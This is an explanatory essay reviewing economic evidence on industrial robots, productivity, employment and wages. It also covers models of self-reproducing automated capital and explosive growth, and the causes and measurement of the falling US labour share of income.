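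Schneider combined 1,849 estimates of the relationship between robots and productivity from 85 studies. Of these, 57 percent were significantly positive and 3 percent significantly negative, but Schneider calculates that significantly positive results were almost 20 times more likely to be published than significantly negative ones. To compare studies that used different units, Schneider converted each result into a partial correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely robots and productivity move together when other factors are held constant. The simple average was 0.09. Giving more precise estimates more weight lowered it to 0.01, and economists usually call anything below 0.07 less than small.

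The correlation of 0.01 suggests that the average published result is too optimistic. It doesn't directly contradict the 0.36 points, because it can't be converted into a percentage gain per robot. Schneider works for VDMA, a German association of machinery makers, and so had no obvious reason to understate what robots achieve.

### Jobs and wages in American and German regions

The strongest evidence of harm to workers comes from the United States. In *Robots and Jobs*, Acemoglu and Restrepo compared commuting zones, areas where most people both live and work, between 1990 and 2007. They had no count of the robots in each zone, so they used a shift-share design, which estimated each zone's exposure from the industries that employed its people. A zone with many car workers counted as highly exposed because carmakers were adding many robots.

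For each additional robot per 1,000 workers, wages fell by 0.42 percent and the share of the population in work fell by 0.2 percentage points, according to MIT Sloan's summary of the published results. If about 60 percent of the population works, roughly three jobs were lost per robot. The total loss was about 400,000 jobs, less than 0.3 percent of American employment, but it was concentrated in a limited number of places.

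Acemoglu and Restrepo found that the zones most exposed to robots had not followed a different trend before 1990. The effect of robots was also distinct from the effects of imports from China and Mexico, offshoring, computers and the decline of routine jobs. General industrial decline is therefore unlikely to explain the losses.

However, comparing regions misses benefits that all of them share, because it measures only how exposed zones did relative to the others. If robots make cars cheaper, for example, buyers gain in every zone, including those without robots. Researchers have to make assumptions about trade between zones to estimate a national total from local losses. The national figures above are smaller than the effect in the zones where firms installed the robots.

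Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, in *Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, studied German regions between 1994 and 2014 and found no fall in total employment. Factories lost about two jobs per robot, or 275,000 in total, but services, especially local firms that sell to other businesses, added enough jobs to make up for the loss. Factories cut jobs mostly by hiring fewer young people. Existing workers tended to stay with their employer, sometimes in a different role, and many earned less as a result.

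German labour institutions may explain part of the contrast with America, but workers across Europe have not been uniformly protected. *Will robot replace workers* (Guarascio, Piccirillo and Reljic, 2024) reviews a study of EU regions by Chiacchio and colleagues, which found that one more robot per 1,000 workers lowered the employment rate by 0.16 to 0.20 percentage points, close to the American figure. But Mann and Püttmann measured automation in American regions by counting patents and found that it increased employment, mainly in services. The estimated effect for the same country can therefore be positive or negative depending on how automation is measured, partly because patents cover much more than robot arms.

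Robots also affect workers in ways that employment and wage figures don't measure. *Robots and the Public Finance of Disability Insurance* (2026) cites research showing that robots reduce workplace injuries in the United States and Germany. It also cites Di Giacomo and Lerch, who found that some workers displaced by robots end up on disability benefits.

### Why firms that buy robots often grow

Studies of individual firms tend to find that employment rises with robot adoption. In the review by Guarascio and colleagues, Spanish firms that adopted robots created jobs on balance and raised their output, while labour's share of their costs fell. Employment and revenue grew faster at Dutch firms that automated than at those that didn't. Aghion and colleagues found that French adopters hired both skilled and unskilled workers.

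Such results can be correct for every firm in the sample and still mislead about the industry. Suppose two firms each employ 100 people to make 1,000 units. One buys robots, which cut the number of workers it needs per 100 units from 10 to 6. It then lowers its price and draws customers away from the other firm.

| | Units before | Units after | Workers before | Workers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
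| Firm with robots | 1,000 | 1,900 | 100 | 114 |
| Rival | 1,000 | 400 | 100 | 40 |
| Both | 2,000 | 2,300 | 200 | 154 |

The firm with robots hired 14 people, while the other lost 60. A researcher who compares only the two firms may conclude that robots create jobs, even though the industry as a whole lost 46. Economists use the term "business stealing" for this effect, in which one firm grows by taking sales from its competitors.

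In France, Acemoglu and colleagues found slightly higher employment at firms that adopted robots. Across industries, though, a 20 percent increase in robot installations was associated with a fall in employment of about 3.2 percent, according to Guarascio and colleagues' summary. Benmelech and Zator also found job gains at adopting firms in Germany and losses across exposed industries and regions, although the losses were small.

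Selection is also a problem, because a firm with a full order book is more likely both to buy robots and to hire, even if neither causes the other. Benmelech and Zator treat robots as a response to labour shortages, and a firm that can't find enough workers usually wants to grow.

Even a study of a whole industry may miss some of the effects on jobs. If the 46 people in the example found work at a nearby restaurant, a regional study would count their new jobs but an industry study would not. The people who lose work might also be in another country. The same review cites studies linking American robots to job losses in areas of Mexico and Colombia that are more exposed to American automation, and no national study of the United States would record those losses. Firm-level, industry-level and regional results differ in large part because each leaves out different people.

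Business stealing also affects who gets the productivity gain. Stiebale and colleagues, cited by Schneider, found that robots raised productivity and profit margins at firms that were already the most productive or profitable, while the rest of the industry gained nothing or lost ground. They conclude that market concentration then keeps prices from falling. In the task model, the productivity effect reaches workers elsewhere through lower prices, so if a few firms dominate, even excellent machines could help workers as little as so-so ones do.

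### Averages across many studies

Guarascio and colleagues combined 644 estimates of robots' effect on employment from 33 studies, and 195 estimates of their effect on wages from 19 of those studies. The average effects were negative but close to zero. The studies also showed publication bias towards negative results, especially for wages, whereas Schneider found the opposite bias in studies of productivity. *Robots and wages* (2025), based on 2,468 estimates from 55 papers, also finds an average wage effect close to zero. It reports little publication bias overall but a bias towards negative results in papers about the United States, so the American wage losses may be somewhat overstated.

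Terzidis, Brakman and colleagues (2025) reach a more hopeful conclusion in *Unpacking the Nexus*, which combines results from 56 studies. They find that technology increases employment among both low-skilled and high-skilled workers. But they studied technology in general, much of which helps people do their work instead of replacing them, so their finding is weak evidence about robots.

These averages are good evidence that robots have not already caused mass unemployment. They are much weaker evidence about the effects of the next few million robots, because most of the data come from places that had few. *Robots, ICT and employment* (Bosone, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026) covers sectors in 20 European countries between 1995 and 2020. More than three quarters of the sectors had no robots at the start. The paper compares sectors by their initial use of robots and by their investment in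 information and communication technology. The table shows the change in annual employment growth associated with a large increase in robots.

| Robots in 1995 | Investment in information technology | Change in annual employment growth |
|---|---|---|
| None | High | +0.4 points |
| Some | Low | +0.8 points |
| Some | High | −0.4 points |

One explanation from Bosone and colleagues is that a sector's first robots require new staff and training, while later ones arrive where staff already know how to use them, which makes it easier to cut jobs. If so, past averages understate job losses as factories add more robots. However, the study measures only correlations. The "large increase" in the table is almost 7 robots per 100 employees, whereas the typical sector added fewer than 0.2, which would correspond to a change in employment growth of about a hundredth of a percentage point.

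### The recent rise in American productivity

American productivity has been growing faster since early 2023. Business output per hour grew by 2.5 percent a year from then to the second quarter of 2026, according to Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco figures in International Business Times' *America's Productivity Is Growing At Its Fastest Pace In Decades* (2026). The rate was 1.5 percent between 2005 and 2022, and 3.3 percent during the computer boom of 1996 to 2004.

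More investment and heavier use of workers and equipment contributed 1.3 percentage points a year to recent productivity growth, nearly double their earlier contribution. That increase of roughly 0.6 points accounts for more than half of the one-point pickup in growth. Any gains from AI making work itself more efficient are part of the remainder, along with the effects of every other cause. Some of the investment went into data centres, so AI may have raised measured productivity through spending on equipment before it helped many other firms produce more.

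Changes in who works also affect average productivity. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* points out that tighter immigration policy has removed many workers from farming and construction, where output per worker is relatively low. This raises the national average even if the remaining workers produce no more than before. A sharp fall in temporary employment has had a similar effect.

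The timing also casts doubt on whether AI explains much of the pickup. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, find that most of the pickup predates current AI and that AI has had only a small effect on total productivity so far. Roytburg (2026), in *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*, reports a similar view from Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, who credits a decade of ordinary automation, cost-cutting and capital spending.

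Economists disagree about how much AI has contributed to productivity growth. *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution* (Frey, 2026) cites a San Francisco Fed productivity measure that removes the effect of running people and machines harder. It grew by only 0.2 percent in the year to the end of 2025. The Harvard economist Jason Furman is more optimistic. According to *AI真的提高了生产力了吗* (冯, 2026), he estimates that AI may have added about half a percentage point in total since 2019, and he expects productivity to grow by around 2.5 percent a year from now on. Ilian Mihov of the business school INSEAD says in the same article that total factor productivity did not drive the gains of 2024 and 2025 and has fallen in 2026.

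Industrial robots can't account for much of the pickup either. If all 38,500 robots that American factories installed in 2025 saved $155,200 a year each, the total would be about $6 billion, or 0.02 percent of the country's output. So if Daco's "ordinary automation" explains the gains, it must consist mostly of software and other machinery. AI's small effect so far is a poor predictor of its effect over the next few years. Carollo and colleagues, who did most of their analysis in June 2026, found that most firms were using AI lightly or not at all, and they expect its effects on productivity to become large.

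## How far machines can build more machines

Robots can raise output per worker, but the number of workers still limits what an economy can produce. A factory owner who has a machine for every worker gains little from buying more, because nobody is free to run them.

A hypothetical economy has a fixed workforce and $100 of machines and buildings, which produce $50 of output a year. A tenth of this capital wears out annually. The elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is one, and owners of capital receive 40 percent of income. Doubling the capital would raise output by only 32 percent. Even if people put all output into new capital, output would level off at 2.9 times its initial amount. By then the economy would have almost 15 times as much capital, and replacing what wore out would take everything it produced. Further growth would require better technology or more people.

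In *Growth, Automation, and the Long Run Share of Labor*, Ray and Mookherjee start from the premise that owners can buy copies of a machine indefinitely, but nobody can copy a person's ability to work. In their model, continued saving therefore leads to more and more automation, even without technical progress. Machines gradually displace people, though wages may keep rising.

### Capital that reproduces itself

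Self-reproducing capital is a set of industries whose machines can make more of all the machines they need, with little or no human labour. No single robot has to copy itself. One plant may smelt steel, another make motors and a third assemble excavators, as long as the plants together can build more of each plant.

In such an economy, machines are also the workforce, so output is proportional to capital:

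output per year = A × capital

growth rate of capital = s × A − d

Here A is the output that each dollar of capital produces in a year, s is the share of output that owners reinvest, and d is the share of capital that wears out each year. In the example above, A is 0.5 and d is 0.1. If owners reinvest everything, capital grows by 40 percent a year and doubles in about two years. If they reinvest half, it grows by 15 percent a year and doubles in five years. If they reinvest a fifth, it doesn't grow, because all the investment goes to replacing worn-out machines. This last case resembles the American economy today, in which people consume about four-fifths of output and most investment replaces old capital, according to Binder.

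In models where production is fully automated, growth does not slow as capital accumulates, because each new batch of machines includes the robots that run it. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, review such models and find that fully automating production would greatly raise growth, even if people still did the research.

### Binder's calculation

How fast machines can multiply depends on how much equipment it takes to make more equipment. Suppose a workshop uses one machine to build one new machine a year, and the power plant that supplies it uses another. Two machines then produce one new machine a year, so the stock can grow by 50 percent annually. If the power plant uses three machines, it takes four to produce each new one, and growth drops to 25 percent.

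The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the fastest possible growth rate for an economy with many industries. At that rate, g, all industries grow together and the following holds for every good:

output = amount used up in production + replacement of worn-out capital + g × capital in place

Only one mix of industries can sustain the maximum rate. Binder calculated it from American government tables for 2017, which show what each of 402 industries buys from the others. The technical version, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, uses the 398 industries that have a matching product in the tables. It adds a robot industry, which Binder assembled from existing ones (40 percent machinery, 30 percent electronics, 20 percent motor vehicles and 10 percent electrical equipment), and a data-centre industry to run the AI.

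The table gives the time that output takes to double. Each row adds a complication to the one above it.

| What the calculation includes | Equipment used as much as today | Equipment used around the clock, with maintenance breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| Cost of robots and computing | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| Costlier mining and energy | 1.4 years | 1.0 years |
| Delays in construction and delivery | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
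| People consuming part of the output | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

In the August 2026 essay, Binder estimates that output would double about every year. If people consumed half of it, both output and the supply of goods and services going to them would double about every 20 months.

In the fastest-growing economy, construction would rise from 4.7 percent of output today to 19.5 percent, and machinery from 1.1 to 17.1 percent. Making robots would account for only 1.4 percent, and data centres for 0.5 percent. Binder therefore writes in the essay that even a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would not slow growth significantly. But in the technical version, that increase would lengthen the doubling time from about 11 months to 18 with equipment running around the clock. The expensive robot cell from the earlier example costs $325,000, almost 11 times as much as Binder's $30,000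 robot, so the slower case is more relevant to narrow automation.

Today's economy would also need time to change its mix of industries. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder estimates that energy output, a rough measure of the economy's size, would take about four years to double and about two years to double again. The first doubling is slow because the machinery and metals industries are so small today. Initial investment matters less. In a simplified version of the model, output doubles after about five years if investors divert 13 percent of national output to the automated industries, and after about twelve if they divert 0.1 percent.

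### Davidson and Hadshar's three stages

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar arrive at a similar speed in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they describe as a rough research note. They expect three stages:

1. AI-directed human labour. AI systems watch people work through wearable cameras, advise them and reorganise whole factories. Physical output rises about tenfold in total.
2. Fully autonomous robot factories. Robots replace the remaining manual workers and build more robots. The number of robots at first doubles in about a year.
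3. Nanotechnology. Very small machines build other machines, and doubling times fall to days or weeks. Davidson and Hadshar base this on how fast fruit flies and rats multiply.

The tenfold gain comes from multiplying three guesses: workers become twice as productive, firms become three times as productive, and twice as many people do manual work. The figure for firms looks too high. Davidson and Hadshar base it on the productivity gap between top firms and the average, but part three of *The AI Industrial Explosion* cites evidence that only about a third of the gap between factories comes from things AI could plausibly improve, such as management. The rest reflects pricing, location and measurement error.

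Davidson and Hadshar estimate the one-year doubling time in two ways. The first starts from American manufacturing, which produces about 48 cents of value a year for each dollar of physical capital. This suggests a doubling time of about two years, which they expect better management by AI to shorten to a year or less. The second starts from a robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 of work a year, so it pays for itself in five months. They lengthen this to between one and two years because building new factories quickly is expensive, then shorten it to about a year because AI would replace paid engineers and managers.

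Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and a colleague with suggesting the approach based on manufacturing capital, and they trust their other method less, so the agreement between the two studies is weak confirmation. They note that the most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years, but that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have all doubled about every two years.

Both studies assume human-level AI for the cognitive work. In Binder's calculation, machines do every job in the industries that make machines, including engineering and management. Davidson and Hadshar assume cheap AI for all cognitive work even in the first stage, when people still do the manual labour.

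### Materials, energy, delays and regulation

Raw materials could limit fast growth even if AI did all the work, and copper is the most worrying metal. Miners worked ore with about 2 percent copper in 1900 and about 0.5 percent today. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that an economy ten times larger would have to use ore with about 0.15 percent. Below roughly 0.1 percent, the copper is bound up in ordinary rock, and extracting it takes perhaps 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Binder answers that aluminium can replace copper in most electrical uses and is practically inexhaustible. Mining is also only about 1 percent of output, so even a large rise in its costs would have little effect on the whole economy. In the discussion of *The Industrial Explosion*, one participant adds that raw materials have never stopped growth before, and that faster growth would supply more machines for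 mining. History is limited evidence here, because past growth gave mining companies decades to adapt.

Energy is a more serious constraint. Building up four times today's capital would use up most of the world's oil, and burning coal on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate. Binder calculates that a fully electric economy would double in about 18 months with solar power and batteries, or 17 months with nuclear power, compared with 11 months on fossil fuels. The solar figure assumes four hours of battery storage. When a reader objected that this is far too little for a reliable supply, Binder agreed and added that batteries can be expensive. Another objection, raised in comments on *The Industrial Explosion*, is that a solar-powered factory needs a certain amount of energy to copy itself, which sets a minimum doubling time. This is mainly a problem for the third stage, when doublings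 take days or weeks.

Construction delays matter more when growth is fast, because capital tied up in a half-built factory could have doubled elsewhere. Most factories take one to two years to build, but builders use materials gradually, so the average material waits only about half that time. Even an average wait of two years for buildings would lengthen the doubling time in Binder's model only from about 11 months to 17. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, and Binder thinks robot crews working around the clock could build plants in three to six months. A participant in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* expects a much slower start, with 10 to 20 years between a fully capable humanoid prototype and 100 million or more cheap, easily repaired robots. In Binder's model, the number of robots passes 20 million about four years after full automation.

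Regulation is the hardest of these limits to quantify. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments, lists it among the main open questions, along with physical bottlenecks and the pace of automation. The review finds explosive growth plausible if AI can broadly replace human labour, but high confidence unwarranted. Binder replies that regulation will slow growth but is unlikely to stop it, because factories would move to places that allow them and those places would become much richer. However, the faster scenarios in the third part of Binder's series assume that permits take no time. The relocation argument also requires that an automated economy can be built almost anywhere, which is much less likely if it still needs many skilled people.

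### The limit with narrow automation

If people must still do a share h of the original work, output can grow to 1/h times its old level before labour runs short again. In Binder's example, h is one task in twenty, so output can grow 20-fold, which would take a little over four years at one doubling a year. If h is one third, output can only triple, which would take about 19 months at the same rate.

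If only a fraction r of the displaced workers can do the remaining work, the limit falls to (h + r × (1 − h)) ÷ h. The table shows how much r affects the limit.

| Share of work people must still do | Output limit if all displaced workers can do it | Output limit if one in five can |
|---|---|---|
| One twentieth | 20 times | 4.8 times |
| One tenth | 10 times | 2.8 times |
| One third | 3 times | 1.4 times |
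| One half | 2 times | 1.2 times |

Much of the remaining work takes years to learn. A former machine loader may become a good repair technician, but probably not before output doubles.

Once labour runs short, output can grow only as fast as h falls or the remaining workers become more productive. If engineers automate 2 percent of the remaining work each year, the limit on output rises by only about 2 percent a year. Binder expects people to have found ways to automate the last tasks by the time output has grown 20-fold. That is plausible if human-level AI does the engineering, but with narrow automation, engineers are themselves part of the scarce labour.

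The economists Jones and Tonetti model a less rigid version of this limit. They call the tasks that people still do "weak links", because output depends heavily on them even when machines do most of the others. Automation speeds up growth in their model, but output is only 4 percent higher in 2040 than it would have been without this speedup, and 19 percent higher in 2060. These numbers are very preliminary. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT to estimate how fast automation proceeds, and they consider that estimate the weakest part of their results.

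No one has measured h for narrow automation, but Binder's mix of industries allows a rough guess. Construction makes up almost a fifth of the fastest-growing economy and is among the work robots do worst. Suppose people still did four-fifths of the construction work and one-fifth of the work in every other industry. If each industry's share of the work matched its share of output, h would be about 0.32 and output could roughly triple. Labour would then run short before capital growth had used up most of the oil.

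Machining, which is central to making machines, is easier to automate, but it still needs people. In the discussion below the essay *It's time for a self-reproducing machine*, a commenter describes a former employer that had been trying for more than a decade to automate production fully. Its robot cells machined, cleaned and measured parts. They often ran for six hours or more without help, although some needed frequent attention. The engineer who wrote the essay estimates, in a comment on Binder's series, that a machine shop staffed by people could produce the value of its own equipment in about a year. If so, equipment can already make equipment quickly, and the main obstacle to self-reproduction is the need for people.

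Some human work grows more slowly than output. If an owner builds 50 identical factories, engineers design the factory and its robot cells only once. Copying factories could therefore make h smaller, even with narrow automation. Repair work grows roughly in step with the number of factories, because 50 factories have about 50 times as many machines that can break. Building sites and ore deposits also differ, so builders and miners can reuse less of their earlier work.

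Chip-making could be a bottleneck even with human-level AI. In the discussion of Binder's series, one reader argues that money may not be enough to expand such a complex industry quickly. Binder replies that chips are a small part of the capital needed and that building more plants can make up for long lead times, but concedes that the problem might not show up in the data, which group chips into a larger category. Simple robots may need fewer advanced chips than human-level AI would, but narrow automation would also leave people to do more of the work of designing and running chip plants.

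Replacing workers with more machinery can also slow self-reproduction. Binder applied the same calculation to older American tables and found that the maximum growth rate has more than halved since 1947. A steel mill that once employed 50 people may now need five, but it uses far more machinery per ton of steel. Binder argues that some of the older methods would be better if robot labour were nearly free. Narrow automation doesn't make labour nearly free, so owners have reason to keep buying labour-saving equipment that takes longer to reproduce.

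### Measuring how close machines are

Trammell proposes tracking a good's network-adjusted capital share, the fraction of its price that goes to owners of capital along the whole supply chain. In an interview with Epoch AI, an AI research organisation, he explains it with a $5 cup of coffee. The café might pay $1 to its staff and $1 to its owners, and spend $3 on beans, cups and electricity. The suppliers divide that $3 among their own workers, owners and suppliers, and those suppliers do the same. If every supplier splits its revenue as the café does, owners receive $1 + $0.60 + $0.36 + …, which adds up to $2.50. The network-adjusted capital share is then 50 percent, although the café's owners keep only 20 percent of the price. Economists can calculate this share for whole industries from the same kind of tables that Binder used.

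A share of 100 percent would mean that no worker is paid anywhere in the supply chain. Trammell says production could then continue even if everyone on Earth died. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in June 2026 that the share for American computers and electronics had been stable at around 50 percent. *Tracking the economic singularity*, a Stanford Digital Economy Lab tracker that Trammell helps run, reported in July 2026 that the share for electronics was flat or slightly falling, and that the highest share in any sector was flat and below its peak from earlier this century.

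The measure is based on money, so it can be misleading about how much production depends on people. A company with a famous brand may have a high capital share because it can charge high prices, even if it needs many workers. Even at a share of 95 percent, machines may not be close to reproducing themselves, because the remaining 5 percent could be the wages of the only technicians who can repair them. Trammell also notes that he calculated the shares only for the United States, while countries such as Japan have automated many industries further. A higher share there would show that more automation is already feasible, and American firms might then catch up quickly.

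## How income is divided between workers and owners

National statisticians divide a country's output into income for workers and income for owners. In the United States, the workers' share has been shrinking for about 25 years. If machines caused this fall, automation is already shifting income to owners. The fall is much weaker evidence about what more machines will do if the cause was trade, monopoly or a change in tax rules. Economists have not settled the question, as the title of Grossman and Oberfield's *The Elusive Explanation for the Declining Labor Share* (2022) suggests.

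### The American record

The most quoted measure of workers' share of income covers American businesses outside farming. It equals total pay and benefits divided by the value added of those businesses in current dollars (Nordqvist, 2026, *U.S. businesses produced more per hour*). The pay total includes an estimate for the self-employed.

The table's figures for 2000 and the first half of 2026 come from *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026). Those for 2013 and 2020 come from Grossman and Oberfield, and the latest from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026).

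| Period | Labour share |
|---|---|
| First quarter of 2000 | 63.9% |
| 2013 | about 56% |
| 2020 | about 58% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 53.7% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 52.8% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 52.7% |

The last figure is the lowest since the series began in 1947. Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve said in a speech that the share stayed between 60 and 65 percent after the Second World War until it began to fall in 2001 (EconoTimes, *US labor share of national income falls to record low*, 2026). Workers had lost about 8 of the 11 points by 2013, nine years before ChatGPT came out, so recent AI didn't start the decline. It may have contributed to the drop of about 5 points since 2020, though Carollo and colleagues found that its effect on productivity was still small in mid-2026.

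The labour share falls when output per hour grows faster than hourly pay, with both adjusted for the prices businesses charge. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, output per hour rose 2.4 percent, while hourly pay rose 0.7 percent after consumer price inflation. If business prices rose as fast as consumer prices, this gap would lower the labour share by almost a percentage point in a year. Much of the difference seems to have gone to profits. At corporations outside finance, profit per unit of output rose 18.7 percent over the year, and labour cost per unit fell 0.8 percent.

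Industrial robots are an unlikely cause of the latest drop. Output per hour in manufacturing fell slightly over the same year, and labour costs per unit of factory output rose 5.2 percent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Since late 2019, manufacturing productivity has grown only 0.3 percent a year.

A separate series measures employees' pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income, the total income generated by production in the country. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reports that this share was 49.6 percent in the third quarter of 2026. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) adds that 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half. This series includes government and housing, and it doesn't count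 any of self-employed people's earnings as pay. Comparing 63.9 percent in 2000 with 49.6 percent in 2026 would therefore exaggerate the fall. Reuters' *US workers' share of GDP skids to fresh record low* (2026) could lead readers to make that mistake, because its headline refers to GDP but the figure in the story is the one for businesses.

### Other countries

Karabarbounis (2023), in *Perspectives on the Labor Share*, documents a continuing decline in the share of income that goes to workers in the United States, other countries and various industries. Grossman and Oberfield report declines of similar size in many countries.

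But the labour share has not fallen everywhere. *Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and Kausik, 2026) reports that it rose by an average of 0.06 percent a year between 1995 and 2021 across Japan and ten European countries, including Germany, France, Sweden and the United Kingdom. That adds up to about one percentage point. The share may still have fallen in some of these countries, and the starting year may matter too, because *Minimum Wages, Firm Size Distribution, and the Labor Share* (Lyu, 2026) dates the decline in major economies from the 1980s.

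Germany, Japan and Sweden all have more robots per manufacturing employee than the United States. If robots were the main cause of falling labour shares, we would expect labour shares to have fallen at least as much in such countries. China is harder to interpret because, although its labour share has dropped markedly according to Lyu, almost everything else about its economy was changing over the same period.

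### What moves the measure without new technology

How much labor's share of American income has fallen depends on the data series. Autor and Kausik cite one series in which it dropped from 67.8 to 58.4 percent between 1987 and 2019. In the series they use for their own calculations, it fell by an average of 0.1 percent a year between 1954 and 2019, a total of roughly 4 percentage points. Several choices by statisticians and taxpayers can produce such differences.

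Self-employment is the oldest problem in measuring labor's share of income. If a plumber earns $80,000 from her own business, part of that is a wage for her work and part is a return on her van and tools, but nobody records the split. American statisticians assume that self-employed people earn as much per hour from their work as employees do. Michael Elsby, Bart Hobijn and Ayşegül Şahin concluded in 2013 that about a third of the decline in the headline labor share up to that time was an artifact of this method.

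Owners who work in their own businesses can also take their pay as profit. A dentist who incorporates her practice may pay herself a salary of $100,000 and take another $200,000 as profit because the tax on profit is lower. The labour share falls, although she does the same work for the same money. Matthew Smith and colleagues estimated from tax records that such relabelling explains about a third of the fall in the labour share of American corporations since 1978.

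The usual measure of the labour share counts depreciation, the loss in value of equipment over time, as part of owners' income. Suppose value added is $100, wages are $60 and equipment loses $15 of its value. The labour share is 60 percent before depreciation, and $60 ÷ $85, or 71 percent, after it. If firms switch to computers that lose value faster, wages might drop to $58 while depreciation rises to $20. The usual share then falls to 58 percent, but the share after depreciation rises to 72.5 percent. Owners need some of their income to replace worn-out machines, so the share after depreciation is more relevant to how much workers and owners can each afford to buy for themselves.

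Housing is a form of capital, so measures that cover the whole economy count rent as capital income, including the rent that homeowners would pay if they didn't own their homes. Rising rents can therefore lower the labour share even if no firm replaces a worker. Trammell cites the economist Matthew Rognlie's work on twentieth-century Britain and France. Once Rognlie excluded housing and allowed for depreciation and changing prices, the capital share fell when capital became more abundant and rose when it became scarcer. The headline American series leaves out owner-occupied homes, so housing affects it less.

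The treatment of intangible assets, such as software and research results, may make the largest difference to the measured labour share. Suppose a company with value added of $1,000 pays $600 in wages, including $100 to engineers who write software for its own use. If statisticians treat the software as a running cost, the labour share is 60 percent. If they treat it as an investment, the company has also produced a $100 asset, so value added rises to $1,100 and the labour share falls to 54.5 percent. American statisticians have moved from the first method to the second, and companies now spend much more on such work. Dongya Koh and colleagues argued in 2020 that this treatment accounts for the entire decline in the American labour share. However, software earns income for its owners, so the new method may be recording a real shift that the old one missed.

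The size of the fall in workers' share of income depends on which adjustments one accepts. Subtracting a third for self-employment leaves about 7.5 of the 11 points lost since 2000, although that estimate covers only the years before 2013. Counting software and research as running costs might eliminate the fall entirely. The recent jump in profits suggests that at least part of the latest drop is real, because corporate profits exclude depreciation and the rental value of people's own homes.

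### What more machines per worker do to the shares

The elasticity of substitution determines how the shares change as capital accumulates. If the elasticity stays constant, the formula is

capital share ÷ labour share = constant × (capital per worker)^((σ − 1) ÷ σ)

where σ is the elasticity. Suppose owners receive 40 percent of income and workers 60 percent, a ratio of 0.67, and capital per worker doubles. At an elasticity of 0.6, the exponent is −0.67, so doubling multiplies the ratio by 0.63. The new ratio is 0.42, which corresponds to a capital share of about 30 percent. At an elasticity of 1.5, the exponent is 0.33, the ratio rises to 0.84 and the capital share to about 46 percent.

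The same model gives the effects on output, pay and the income that each unit of capital earns.

| Elasticity | Capital share | Output per worker | Average pay | Income per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 30% | +27% | +49% | −53% |
| 1.0 | 40% | +32% | +32% | −34% |
| 1.5 | 46% | +35% | +22% | −23% |

In the last row, the labour share falls from 60 to 54 percent, but average pay still rises by 22 percent because growth in output more than offsets the smaller share. Owners would gain more than workers.

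Automating a new task changes the constant in the formula, so the labour share can fall even at a low elasticity.

Autor and Kausik argue that automation which lowers the labour share would raise wages in all twelve countries they study. They prove that in a competitive economy the labour share at which wages are highest depends only on capital per worker, and they estimate that the labour share in each of these countries is above that level. They also estimate that lowering the American labour share by 1 percent, for example from 60 to 59.4 percent, would raise wages by 2.4 percent.

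That estimate deserves little weight, because it depends on the units in which they count capital. At an elasticity of one, their equation becomes

output per hour = A × (capital per hour)^(capital share)

where A is total factor productivity. Suppose there is $200 of capital for each hour worked, and the capital share rises from 40 to 41 percent while A stays the same. Output then rises by 5.4 percent. If one enters the same capital as 0.2 thousand dollars, output falls by 1.6 percent. Changing dollars into thousands of dollars can't alter what automation does to wages.

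The weaker claim, that pay can rise while the labour share falls, doesn't depend on the estimate. Autor and Kausik point out that it would not hold if the share fell because firms used market power to charge more or pay less, since wages would then fall without any gain in output to make up for it.

### Rival explanations of the decline

Karabarbounis and Neiman attribute the fall in the labour share to cheaper equipment. Computers and other machines became much less expensive relative to wages, so firms bought more of them, and at their elasticity of 1.25 this raised the capital share. Even if that elasticity is right, the effect is too small to explain the whole American fall since 2000. By the formula above, capital per worker would have had to grow about tenfold, and it grew far less. Autor and Kausik estimate the elasticity at 0.92 for the United States and 0.72 for the other eleven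 countries, although the second estimate is imprecise. At those values, cheaper equipment would have raised the labour share.

Automation of new tasks avoids this problem because it lowers the labour share at any elasticity. Industrial robots are far too few to explain the fall in the labour share by themselves. Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimate implies that they had displaced less than 0.3 percent of American workers by 2007. An explanation based on automation therefore has to rest mostly on software and other machinery, whose effects are harder to isolate. Lyu cites a study by Harrison, based on millions of company records, which found that technology was the most important cause, ahead of market power.

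David Autor and other colleagues propose a third explanation, the rise of "superstar firms", very efficient companies that pay out a small part of their value added in wages and have been taking sales from other firms. A country's labour share can then fall even if no company reduces its own. Suppose one firm has a labour share of 70 percent and another 40 percent. If each produces half of total output, the average is 55 percent. If the second firm's part of output grows to 80 percent, the average falls to 46 percent. Even if both firms then raised their labour share by 3 points, the average would be 49 percent, below where it started.

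American manufacturing followed this pattern closely. Kehrig and Vincent, whose results Lyu summarises, found that the labour share of the typical manufacturing firm rose by 3 percentage points between 1967 and 2012, while the share for manufacturing as a whole fell by 20 points. These results fit automation that a few large firms adopt and then use to undersell their rivals, as in the earlier example of the two competing firms. They are hard to reconcile with automation spreading evenly across factories. The growth of dominant firms is only a partial explanation, because it does not explain why those firms employ so few people for what they produce.

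Lyu argues that large firms can afford more machinery, so shifting output to them lowers the labour share even if they have no power over prices. To test this, Lyu studied Chinese minimum wage increases between 1998 and 2007. The increases drove some small, labour-intensive firms out of business, output moved to larger ones, and the labour share fell. Lyu reports that a typical increase lowered the share by 0.11 percentage points, or 3.5 percent of its average. Both figures can be right only if the average share was about 3 percent, which seems too low, so the direction of the result is more informative than its size.

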